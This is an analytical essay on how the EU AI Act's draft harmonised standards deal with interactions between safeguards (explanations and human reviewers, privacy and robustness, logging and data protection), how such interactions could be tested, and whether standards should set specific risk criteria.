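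Adversarial training can also make a model leak more about its training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Its advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large against adversarially trained models as against ordinary ones. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, lists membership inference among confidentiality attacks and puts attacks that use altered inputs under a separate heading. A provider that dealt with the two headings one after the other could make its model more vulnerable to membership inference while protecting it against altered inputs.

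### Explanations and human reviewers

The benefits example assumed that explanations make reviewers less careful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found some support for this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight, and whose calculations were either visible or hidden. People were better at predicting what the model would do when it was simple and visible. But those who saw the model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

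Explanations can also reduce over-reliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. When checking took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the AI's answer.

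A housing-benefit explanation might therefore help a reviewer more if it quotes the claimant's recorded income, which the reviewer can compare with a payslip in seconds, than if it lists 20 weighted factors. Explanations can help or hinder the reviewer depending on the task and the form of the explanation, so a standard can't assume the effect in advance, and this pair of requirements is a strong candidate for testing.

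### Logging and data protection

Logging conflicts with data protection. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, while EU data protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Suppose the benefits tool decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 1,000 of them. If claimants discover half of these errors within six months and 90% within two years, extending the period from six months to two years would let the city trace 900 of them instead of 500. It would also increase the number of people in the log from 50,000 to 200,000.

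Removing names from the logs can protect privacy, but it makes the logs less useful to claimants who were wrongly refused. If nobody can link an entry to a claimant, the city can count wrongful refusals but can't find the people it owes money. CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, has a heading on log protection and privacy and defines de-identification as removing the association between identifying attributes and a person. It also links how long a provider keeps logs to whether a harm is irreversible, so at least one side of the trade-off depends on the risk. The Joint Research Centre also expected trade-offs in logging, but its examples were the volume of data and the system's resources.

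### Predicting interactions among defences

In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed how defences against one risk to security, privacy or fairness change a model's exposure to others. They proposed that most of these effects come from overfitting, which means fitting the training data better than new data, and from memorising particular examples. Differential privacy fits this account well. It reduces memorisation, which protects people in the training data, but a model may have to memorise unusual examples to handle unusual people correctly. The researchers used the account to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and confirmed both in experiments.

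A defence that raises an unrelated risk is a trade-off in the sense used above, since the risk arises without a second defence. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan dealt with pairs of defences more directly in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024). Their method, Def\Con, predicts whether defences will stay effective when a developer combines them, without training and testing each combination. Its predictions were right for 90% of the combinations in earlier studies and 81% of 30 new ones they tested.

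The method is 81% accurate, so a provider that used it on 15 pairs would get about three of them wrong. That is accurate enough to decide what to test first, but not to replace the test. The method also covers only defences inside a model and can't predict how a caseworker will respond to an explanation. *Amulet* (2025), a software library from the same line of research, collects attacks, defences and metrics so that developers can measure such side effects. This work shows that providers can study interactions inside the model with reasonable effort, but interactions that involve people still need experiments with human participants.

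### How the European standards divide the requirements

The committee writing the European standards has divided the Act's requirements among many documents. The division below comes from the Portail Qualité list and two projects that began in August 2026.

| Requirement | European standard |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 |
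| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Part 4 of the same series |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Part 5 of the same series |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 |

Since the CEN-CENELEC committee split its earlier drafts, explanations and human reviewers have been covered by separate standards, as have accuracy and robustness. Separate documents are easier to finish and update, but the groups writing them have to coordinate. The committee's second working group handles the draft on risk management, the fourth handles logging, accuracy and robustness, and the fifth handles cybersecurity.

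A normative reference makes another document's content part of a standard's requirements. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, has only one, to prEN 18229-1, which now covers only logging. The draft therefore has no normative reference to the current documents on transparency, oversight, accuracy or robustness, though its clauses could still deal with these subjects directly.

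The logging draft refers back to prEN 18228, which makes sense because a provider has to know the hazardous situations before it can decide which events to log. The two drafts therefore address a dependency between requirements. To address an interaction, they would need a clause requiring the provider to check how one measure changes the effect of another.

The cybersecurity draft has no normative references. CEN-CENELEC intends it for use alongside the other standards, and its methods are meant to contribute to the overall risk management process. It uses the AI Act's definition of risk, but it also defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that mentions harm to an organisation. A provider that took R from a cybersecurity assessment could therefore be counting its own losses, and would have to re-estimate the risk to people before using the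 formula.

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, has a heading on "Harmonized standard interactions", but the text under it explains which document supports which article. Another clause requires the provider to describe how the processes of its quality management system interact. A provider could follow both passages fully without learning that meeting one requirement interferes with another, for example that its explanations distract its reviewers.

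CEN's human oversight draft comes closer. Its contents list has headings on "Overload and conflict" and on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Such a test would reveal the problem in the benefits example if the provider ran it with and without explanations, but the headings don't show whether the draft requires that comparison.

The committee is also preparing a technical report, TR 18347. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, describes it as information on how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. The report will contain no guidance or requirements and won't lead to a presumption of conformity. It may help a provider find the right documents, but it can't meet the Joint Research Centre's request for standards that explicitly capture trade-offs between requirements.

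The verification method of Buscemi and colleagues also groups its checks by requirement. It has no label for checks that an assessor should repeat with another safeguard switched off.

### Risks that come from the safeguards

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, already covers part of this problem. Its clause on risks arising from risk control measures requires the manufacturer to review whether its chosen measures introduce new hazards or hazardous situations, and whether they change the risks it has already estimated. The manufacturer must then manage any new or increased risk in the same way as the others.

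The requirement to review existing estimates is close to a rule on interactions. In the benefits example, adding explanations to a system that already has a reviewer changes the estimated risk of wrongful refusal, so the provider would have to revise the estimate. But the clause doesn't prescribe a test, so a manufacturer could conclude from discussion alone that nothing has changed.

It is unclear from the contents list whether prEN 18228 has an equivalent. Its clause on risk control has headings for the implementation and verification of measures, the evaluation of residual risk and the completeness of risk control, which closely match headings in ISO 14971. The draft lacks the medical-device standard's separate heading for risks arising from the measures, but the duty could still appear under another heading. If it is missing, the committee could easily adapt the wording in ISO 14971.

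### Testing 15 pairs in 32 runs

A provider that tests the finished system with every safeguard on measures the combined risk directly. For the benefits tool, it would find 7 wrongful refusals per 1,000, regardless of the results of the separate tests. The provider can compare that figure with a limit, but it has to vary the safeguards to learn that the city would do better without the explanations.

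Suppose the tool has six measures that the provider can switch on or off: rebalanced training data, private training, adversarial training, explanations, warnings on uncertain cases and a human reviewer. There are 15 pairs of measures and 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of settings. Testing all 64 is called a full factorial design.

The provider can halve the number of combinations it tests by including only those in which an even number of measures is on. There are 32 of these: one with none on, 15 with two, 15 with four and one with all six. For any pair of measures, 8 combinations have both on, 8 have only the first, 8 have only the second and 8 have neither. The provider averages the risk in each set of eight and puts the four averages into the formula. It can do this for all 15 pairs with the same 32 results.

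Testing only some of the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. The estimated interaction between explanations and the reviewer also includes any joint interaction among the other four measures. Statisticians usually assume that such four-way effects are negligible. If the provider doubts this for a particular pair, it can run some of the missing combinations. Ten measures would give 1,024 combinations and 45 pairs, but a well-chosen set of 128 combinations would be enough to estimate every pair's interaction under similar assumptions.

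The half-size design reduces the number of versions to set up, but not the number of claims needed. Because wrongful refusals are rare, the provider would need about 107,000 claims in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 3 per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. The same claims can be used to test all 15 pairs, whereas 15 separate experiments would need about 1.6 million.

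The test would take less work if it used claims that the tool is known to decide wrongly. An interaction of 3 per 1,000 claims becomes 3 in every 10 wrong decisions, so about 350 wrong decisions would be enough, or 11 for each combination. If the provider hides each one among nine correct decisions, the test needs about 3,500 files. Reviewers would read half of them, which would take roughly 290 hours at ten minutes a file. The correct decisions also show whether a safeguard introduces errors of its own.

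This test has weaknesses. Reviewers who meet an error in every tenth file may stay more alert than those who meet one in a hundred. With 15 pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54%, so the provider should repeat the test for any pair that stands out. If one measure can't operate without another, the provider can't test every combination and has to treat the two as a single measure. The provider should run the test on past claims, since it can't remove legally required safeguards from live cases.

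### Evidence for choosing the pairs

Most providers would not have the resources to test every pair of requirements, so a standard would have to specify which pairs matter. Choosing them would require results from many systems, reported in the same form. Each report would give the four risks in the formula, the number of cases behind each risk, and how the provider implemented the measures. Providers would also have to report pairs that showed no interaction, because published studies probably favour surprising conflicts.

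Suppose researchers collect such results for 40 systems and count how often removing or redesigning one measure of a pair would have reduced harm.

| Pair | Systems where a change would have reduced harm |
|---|---|
| Explanations and human reviewer | 14 of 40 |
| Private training and rebalanced data | 9 of 40 |
| Adversarial training and warnings | 0 of 40 |

These invented results would justify a compulsory test for the first pair. If nearly all 14 problems disappear when reviewers record their own view before they see the explanation, the standard could require that order instead, which would be cheaper than testing every system. If all nine problems with the second pair occur in systems where some group makes up less than 5% of the training data, the standard could limit the test to those systems. The test for the third pair could stay optional, although finding no problems in 40 systems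 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Researchers should also check whether a desk review would have found the same pairs. They could give independent assessors the design documents for the 40 systems and ask them to predict which measures would conflict. If the assessors found 12 of the 14 conflicts between explanations and reviewers and raised few false alarms, a standard could require a written review first and a test only where the review finds a likely conflict. If the assessors found only three, a provider's written "due consideration" would be poor evidence that its safeguards work together, and the case for compulsory testing would be much stronger.

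## Why standards leave these points open, and whether they should

The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, expressly leaves acceptable risk levels to each provider, but the problem of open requirements extends beyond this standard. In February 2025 the European Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards. Its main criticisms concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards work together, and their structure and scope. The Commission described the review a year later in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The reply doesn't identify which clauses were at fault, and the standards committee has since revised the drafts.

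### One text for every sector

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) conclude that a horizontal standard, which covers all sectors, can require risk management, tests and documentation, but can't set performance thresholds that make sense everywhere. They point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

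Some of the numbers missing from the standards were already missing from the law. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, compares the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which required an "appropriate level of accuracy", with older EU product laws, one of which sets maximum noise levels for watercraft in decibels. Under the EU's system, legislators are supposed to make the political decisions and leave only technical ones to standards bodies, so Galvagna sees the vague wording as a transfer of political power to private organisations.

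The range of uses explains why the draft standard sets no common failure rate, but is a much weaker reason for leaving out a common method, since any provider can report how many cases it tested.

### A starting point in organisational standards

The risk-management project began with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which were written for a different purpose and focus much more on the organisation than on the product. CEN-CENELEC originally proposed to compare them with Article 9 of the AI Act, then write text to fill the gaps.

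This approach fits badly with the European Commission's criteria for harmonised standards. The Commission says its checklist calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. It also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, because the standard's objectives and understanding of risk differ fundamentally from the Act's.

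But the text that leaves risk levels to the provider comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, a product-safety standard, so the organisational standards can't be the direct source of the open acceptability criterion. The organisational starting point better explains why the committee lost time, since it had to move to a different concept of risk.

The original proposal also promised "check lists for AI risk management", a non-exhaustive overview of the state of the art that would catalogue risk sources, harms and countermeasures specific to AI. Portail Qualité now lists such a checklist as a separate technical report under development. A technical report gives information and can't impose requirements. If the checklist mentioned employment gaps as a source of unfair scores, the provider of a CV-screening tool might think to test for this, but an assessor couldn't fail the provider just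 for ignoring the list.

### Consensus drafting after missed deadlines

Experts who disagree about a number can often agree on the word "appropriate". Vague clauses plausibly arise this way, but outsiders can't check the drafts because the committee's working documents are confidential.

The quality management standard shows how hard it can be to get national bodies to agree on a text that experts support. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the working group had agreed unanimously on the draft in October 2025. The national standards bodies then voted on the draft but did not give it enough support, and the enquiry produced 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The number of comments doesn't show whether the bodies found the text too vague or too demanding. The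 committee resolved the comments and published the standard in October 2026.

Time pressure made careful drafting harder. The European Parliament's research service records that the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 their technical boards asked the committee to set up small groups to finish the six most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed publication without a final formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair prepared a plan to address their concerns.

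In November 2025 the ETUC newsletter reported that the risk-management group was still working through requests to reconsider clause 5, which covers the risk management process. The group finished the draft in December, so it had little time to try out the wording on real systems.

The rush at the end of 2025 can't have caused the problem, because the Commission had criticised the level of detail eight months before the boards adopted these measures. More time would have helped only if the committee had used it to settle disagreements it was avoiding.

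### Who sits on the committee

In spring 2025 the committee surveyed its members and observers on matters such as nationality, gender and the interests they represent. It received responses from 146 of the 195 eligible people. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the results showed civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

The survey doesn't establish that. As ETUC acknowledges, the responses may not represent the whole committee. If 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, belonged to the groups the Commission named, and all 49 people who didn't respond worked for companies, those groups would make up only 38% of the committee. The "independents" category could also include consultants to AI companies.

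The unsigned article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a different count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group found that, of 143 committee members, 55% represented corporate or consultancy interests, 16% came from academia and 9% represented civil society. The two counts may classify consultants differently, and neither measures how much influence each member has over the text.

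Headcounts also don't measure how hard it is to take part. Galvagna interviewed a small number of experts, most of whom described barriers to civil society participation, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. EU grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions' ETUC, but they cover all of the two organisations' work on standards, including subjects other than AI.

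It is harder to show that the committee's make-up produces open clauses. Companies may want freedom to set their own limits, but they also want to know what they must do to comply. The European Commission argues that industry needs a central role because it has the technical expertise and will be the main user of the standards. The organisation that represents small businesses leads the working group on risk management. A small provider might prefer a clear rule it can follow without hiring a consultant, or an open rule that doesn't require an expensive test.

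Minutes could show who argued for a specific requirement and who opposed it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it doesn't receive the minutes directly, and that the committee's online platform identifies experts only by the national body that appointed them. It also said it must refuse public access to preparatory documents if disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

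The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not think this settled the matter. In her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's highest court has recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the bodies that develop the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Better records would help outsiders identify why clauses are vague, but would not make the clauses more precise.

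### Measurement methods still in development

A test is suitable for a standard only if independent laboratories get similar results from it. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is difficult for AI because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and a laboratory that keeps the software and hardware constant to prevent this may no longer be testing the model under the conditions of actual use.

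Two laboratories might run a screening tool on the same 10,000 applications and find 23 and 27 wrongful rejections. With a limit of 25, the tool passes in one laboratory and fails in the other. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring stable measurements instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure the tool under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in controlled ways and report how much the result changed.

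Because the methods are immature, standards have good reason not to prescribe one benchmark for every system or list every combination of safeguards that a provider must test. But this doesn't justify letting providers omit the uncertainty in their results. If every provider reports results in its own way, researchers can't compare them, and the methods will take longer to mature.

### The argument for open standards

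The case for leaving decisions to providers has four premises.

**Uses differ too much for common numbers.** This is true of failure rates, for the reasons Bisconti and Galisai give. Opponents can reply that providers could still share rules for choosing and testing a limit. Defenders of open standards can answer that methods differ too, since nobody should test for a rare disaster by waiting for it to happen. A standard could address this by offering several methods and stating when each applies. The premise therefore supports omitting a universal limit, but not the methods for choosing and testing one.

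One argument for letting providers set their own limits on acceptable risk is that a provider usually knows more than a committee about how its system fails. But a provider that builds on another company's model may know little about that model, and technical knowledge can't settle how much harm other people should have to accept. A limit set by a committee could still be even less well informed. A reasonable compromise is for the provider to propose the limit and give its reasons, so that others can challenge them.

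**Process rules have worked for medical devices.** Manufacturers have long used ISO 14971, which sets no universal level of acceptable risk. But they use it alongside product standards that set numerical limits, such as on the electric current that may leak from a device into a patient, and outside bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. Defenders of the process approach can answer that those product standards took decades to develop, so AI has to start with process rules too. That is a good argument for writing the general standard first, but it also implies that more specific ones should follow.

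**Fixed numbers go out of date.** EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that a European standard takes six years on average to develop. A limit based on the tools of 2026 could be far too lenient by 2032, and a poor tool that met it would still benefit from the presumption of conformity. Opponents of this argument can answer that an old limit at least excludes the worst tools. Standards writers could also put numbers in a short separate document that is easier to revise, or tie the limit to the measured performance of current tools. The argument is convincing for failure rates in a fast-moving field, but a rule that providers must state their sample size won't go out of date.

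### The argument for specific standards

The opposing argument starts from the presumption of conformity, which is justified only if the standard distinguishes systems that meet the legal requirements from systems that don't.

Suppose one provider accepts up to 25 wrongful rejections in 10,000 applications, another accepts up to 250, and each tool stays within its provider's limit. If the standard requires only a clear criterion set in advance, the authority has to presume that both tools comply.

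An assessor can easily confirm that the provider wrote down its limit before the test, so someone who favours open standards could argue that a process is checkable too. But that check doesn't establish whether the residual risk is acceptable, which is the requirement in Article 9(5). The Commission's own checklist supports a stricter check. Under the checklist, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

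The second premise is that providers gain from lenient criteria. Retraining the screening tool might cost €200,000 and prevent 40 wrongful rejections a year. The provider would pay for it, but applicants, who are not its customers, would benefit. A provider that chose a lenient limit could skip the retraining and still record the risk as acceptable.

Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation can discourage this. They work best when victims know what happened to them, as someone injured by an exploding battery does. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool rarely learns of the mistake, so these pressures are likely to be weak for recruitment and stronger for products that cause visible injuries.

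Third, many providers assess their own compliance. Article 43 of the AI Act provides for this internal control, without an outside body, for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment and education. A company that benefits from a lenient criterion may therefore choose the criterion, run the test and judge the result.

When national authorities later inspect a system, they can check the provider's stated number of failures against the test records. They have much less evidence to use if they disagree with a statement that the risk is "acceptable". A dishonest provider could lie about a precise requirement as easily as a vague one, but an inspector could more easily show that the precise statement was false.

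Overall, the arguments favor standards that specify methods and evidence but don't set universal failure rates. A rule on methods would still let the second provider accept 250 wrongful rejections. To prevent that, either the standard would have to set a limit, or someone other than the provider would need the authority to reject the limit it chose.

### Required methods without fixed numbers

A horizontal standard could fix how providers set and test a limit while leaving its value open. Compare two invented clauses. The first is open:

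> The provider shall evaluate whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The second prescribes a method:

> Before testing, the provider shall record the highest rate of each harm that it will accept, both overall and for each group at higher risk. It shall explain each limit. It shall report the number of trials and failures, and show with 95% confidence that each rate is within its limit.

The second clause contains no failure rate, so it could apply to many kinds of system. It prevents a provider from passing a test because of a lucky result in a small sample, or from using an average to hide a badly affected group. It also lets an inspector see a limit of 250.

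The clause's main disadvantage is the cost of large samples, which is harder for a start-up to bear than for a large company. It would also need an alternative for harms too rare or too dangerous to count in a test. A standard might reduce the cost by letting providers pool test data, or by accepting a lower confidence level for less serious harms.

### Standards for particular sectors

A sector standard could add the missing numbers. Bisconti and Galisai propose that horizontal standards define families of tests, and that separate profiles set the thresholds for each use. A profile for hospital triage could specify the minimum share of urgent cases that a tool must detect. A profile for railways could use the same kinds of test with different thresholds.

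This division keeps the methods comparable and lets people who know the field debate the numbers. It also creates more documents and more chances that none of them will cover a given issue. Bisconti and Galisai warn that sector authorities and digital authorities may each assume the other is checking a particular safeguard, so they recommend joint work and training across both fields.

Sector profiles may also arrive slowly. According to ETUC, in September 2025 the technical board postponed new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. Job applicants may wait longest for a useful limit, because recruitment has less of a tradition of safety standards to build on than hospitals and railways do.

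### Common specifications

The third option is for the Commission to write the missing rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt common specifications in certain cases, such as when the standards bodies miss a deadline or their standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. A system that follows these specifications gets a presumption of conformity, as it would with a harmonised standard.

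Galvagna recommended this route for the fundamental rights questions that harmonised standards don't resolve. She also suggested that a public benchmarking institute could add substantive standards to the committee's documents, which focus on procedure and documentation. Common specifications would give a public body responsibility for choices that private standards bodies lack the authority to make. But they wouldn't make measurement easier, and the Commission would still have to find numbers that suit very different systems.

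The European Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications and preferred to support the committee. It said it could issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Waiting avoids duplicate work, but a decision in 2027 would leave little time to write specifications before the rules for the listed uses apply that December.

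In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation for all sectors. According to EUbusiness, it would clarify the use of common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure" and set clearer deadlines. It would also allow interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. The Commission expects the changes to cut average development time from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so providers can't rely on it for 2027.

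### Do two assessors reach the same verdict?

Standards writers can test whether a clause is specific enough before they publish it. They could give two assessors the same 100 risk files and ask each to judge independently which files meet the clause.

Suppose both assessors pass 60 files and both fail 10. They disagree on the other 30, with each passing 15 that the other fails. They agree on 70% of the files, which sounds fairly good. But each assessor passes 75 files in total, so two people who passed 75% of files at random would often agree by luck:

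chance agreement = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.2, a provider's result depends heavily on which assessor it gets.

Now suppose two other assessors judge the same files under the more specific clause.

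| | Open clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 60 | 65 |
| Both fail | 10 | 25 |
| One passes, one fails | 30, split evenly | 10, split evenly |
| Agreement | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 62.5% | 58% |
| Kappa | 0.20 | 0.76 |

With 100 files, the 95% ranges are roughly −0.04 to 0.44 for the open clause and 0.62 to 0.90 for the specific one, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. A real trial should use several pairs of assessors for each clause, because one pair might happen to think alike.

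The choice of files also matters. If both assessors pass the same 90 files and disagree on the other 10, with each passing five, they again agree on 90%. But kappa is about −0.05, because when nearly every file passes, chance alone would produce that much agreement. The trial therefore needs plenty of weak files as well as good ones.

High agreement also doesn't prove that the clause is sensible, since assessors would agree perfectly on a rule to pass every file longer than 50 pages. The organisers should therefore plant known defects in some files, such as a test that left out the group most at risk, and count how many the assessors catch under each clause.

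Assessors should record their reasons too. If 24 of the 30 disagreements concern whether the provider tested the right people, the committee can tighten the clause on that point and leave the others open. With two assessors for each version and half a day for each file, the whole trial would take 200 working days, which is a modest amount of work for a standard that providers across Europe will use.

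### What assurance pilots have tested

In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that used generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. Such a pairing can show which tests are practical for a real application and what information a tester needs from the company. Measuring how far testing firms agree would require a second firm to test the same application without seeing the first firm's results.

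The European evidence has a similar limit. The case study by Buscemi and colleagues applied a verification method to one system from the truck maker Scania. This shows that the method is usable, but not that different assessors would reach the same verdict. In the European Commission's review of February 2025, about a dozen officials from several units and the Joint Research Centre examined the wording of the draft standards, so the review couldn't measure how consistently assessors would apply that wording to a provider's files.

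Research on benchmarks gives some reason to expect assessors to disagree. The reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study of 445 benchmarks agreed only moderately, even though they were answering set questions about published papers. Assessors of a high-risk system will have longer files to read and will face commercial pressure to reach a verdict.

A trial of prEN 18228 could begin while the committee resolves the enquiry comments. Providers could supply files with trade secrets removed, and the organisers could start with the clauses on acceptability criteria and test plans, where providers probably have the most discretion. If assessors disagreed widely, the committee could revise those clauses before the Commission decided whether to cite the standard.
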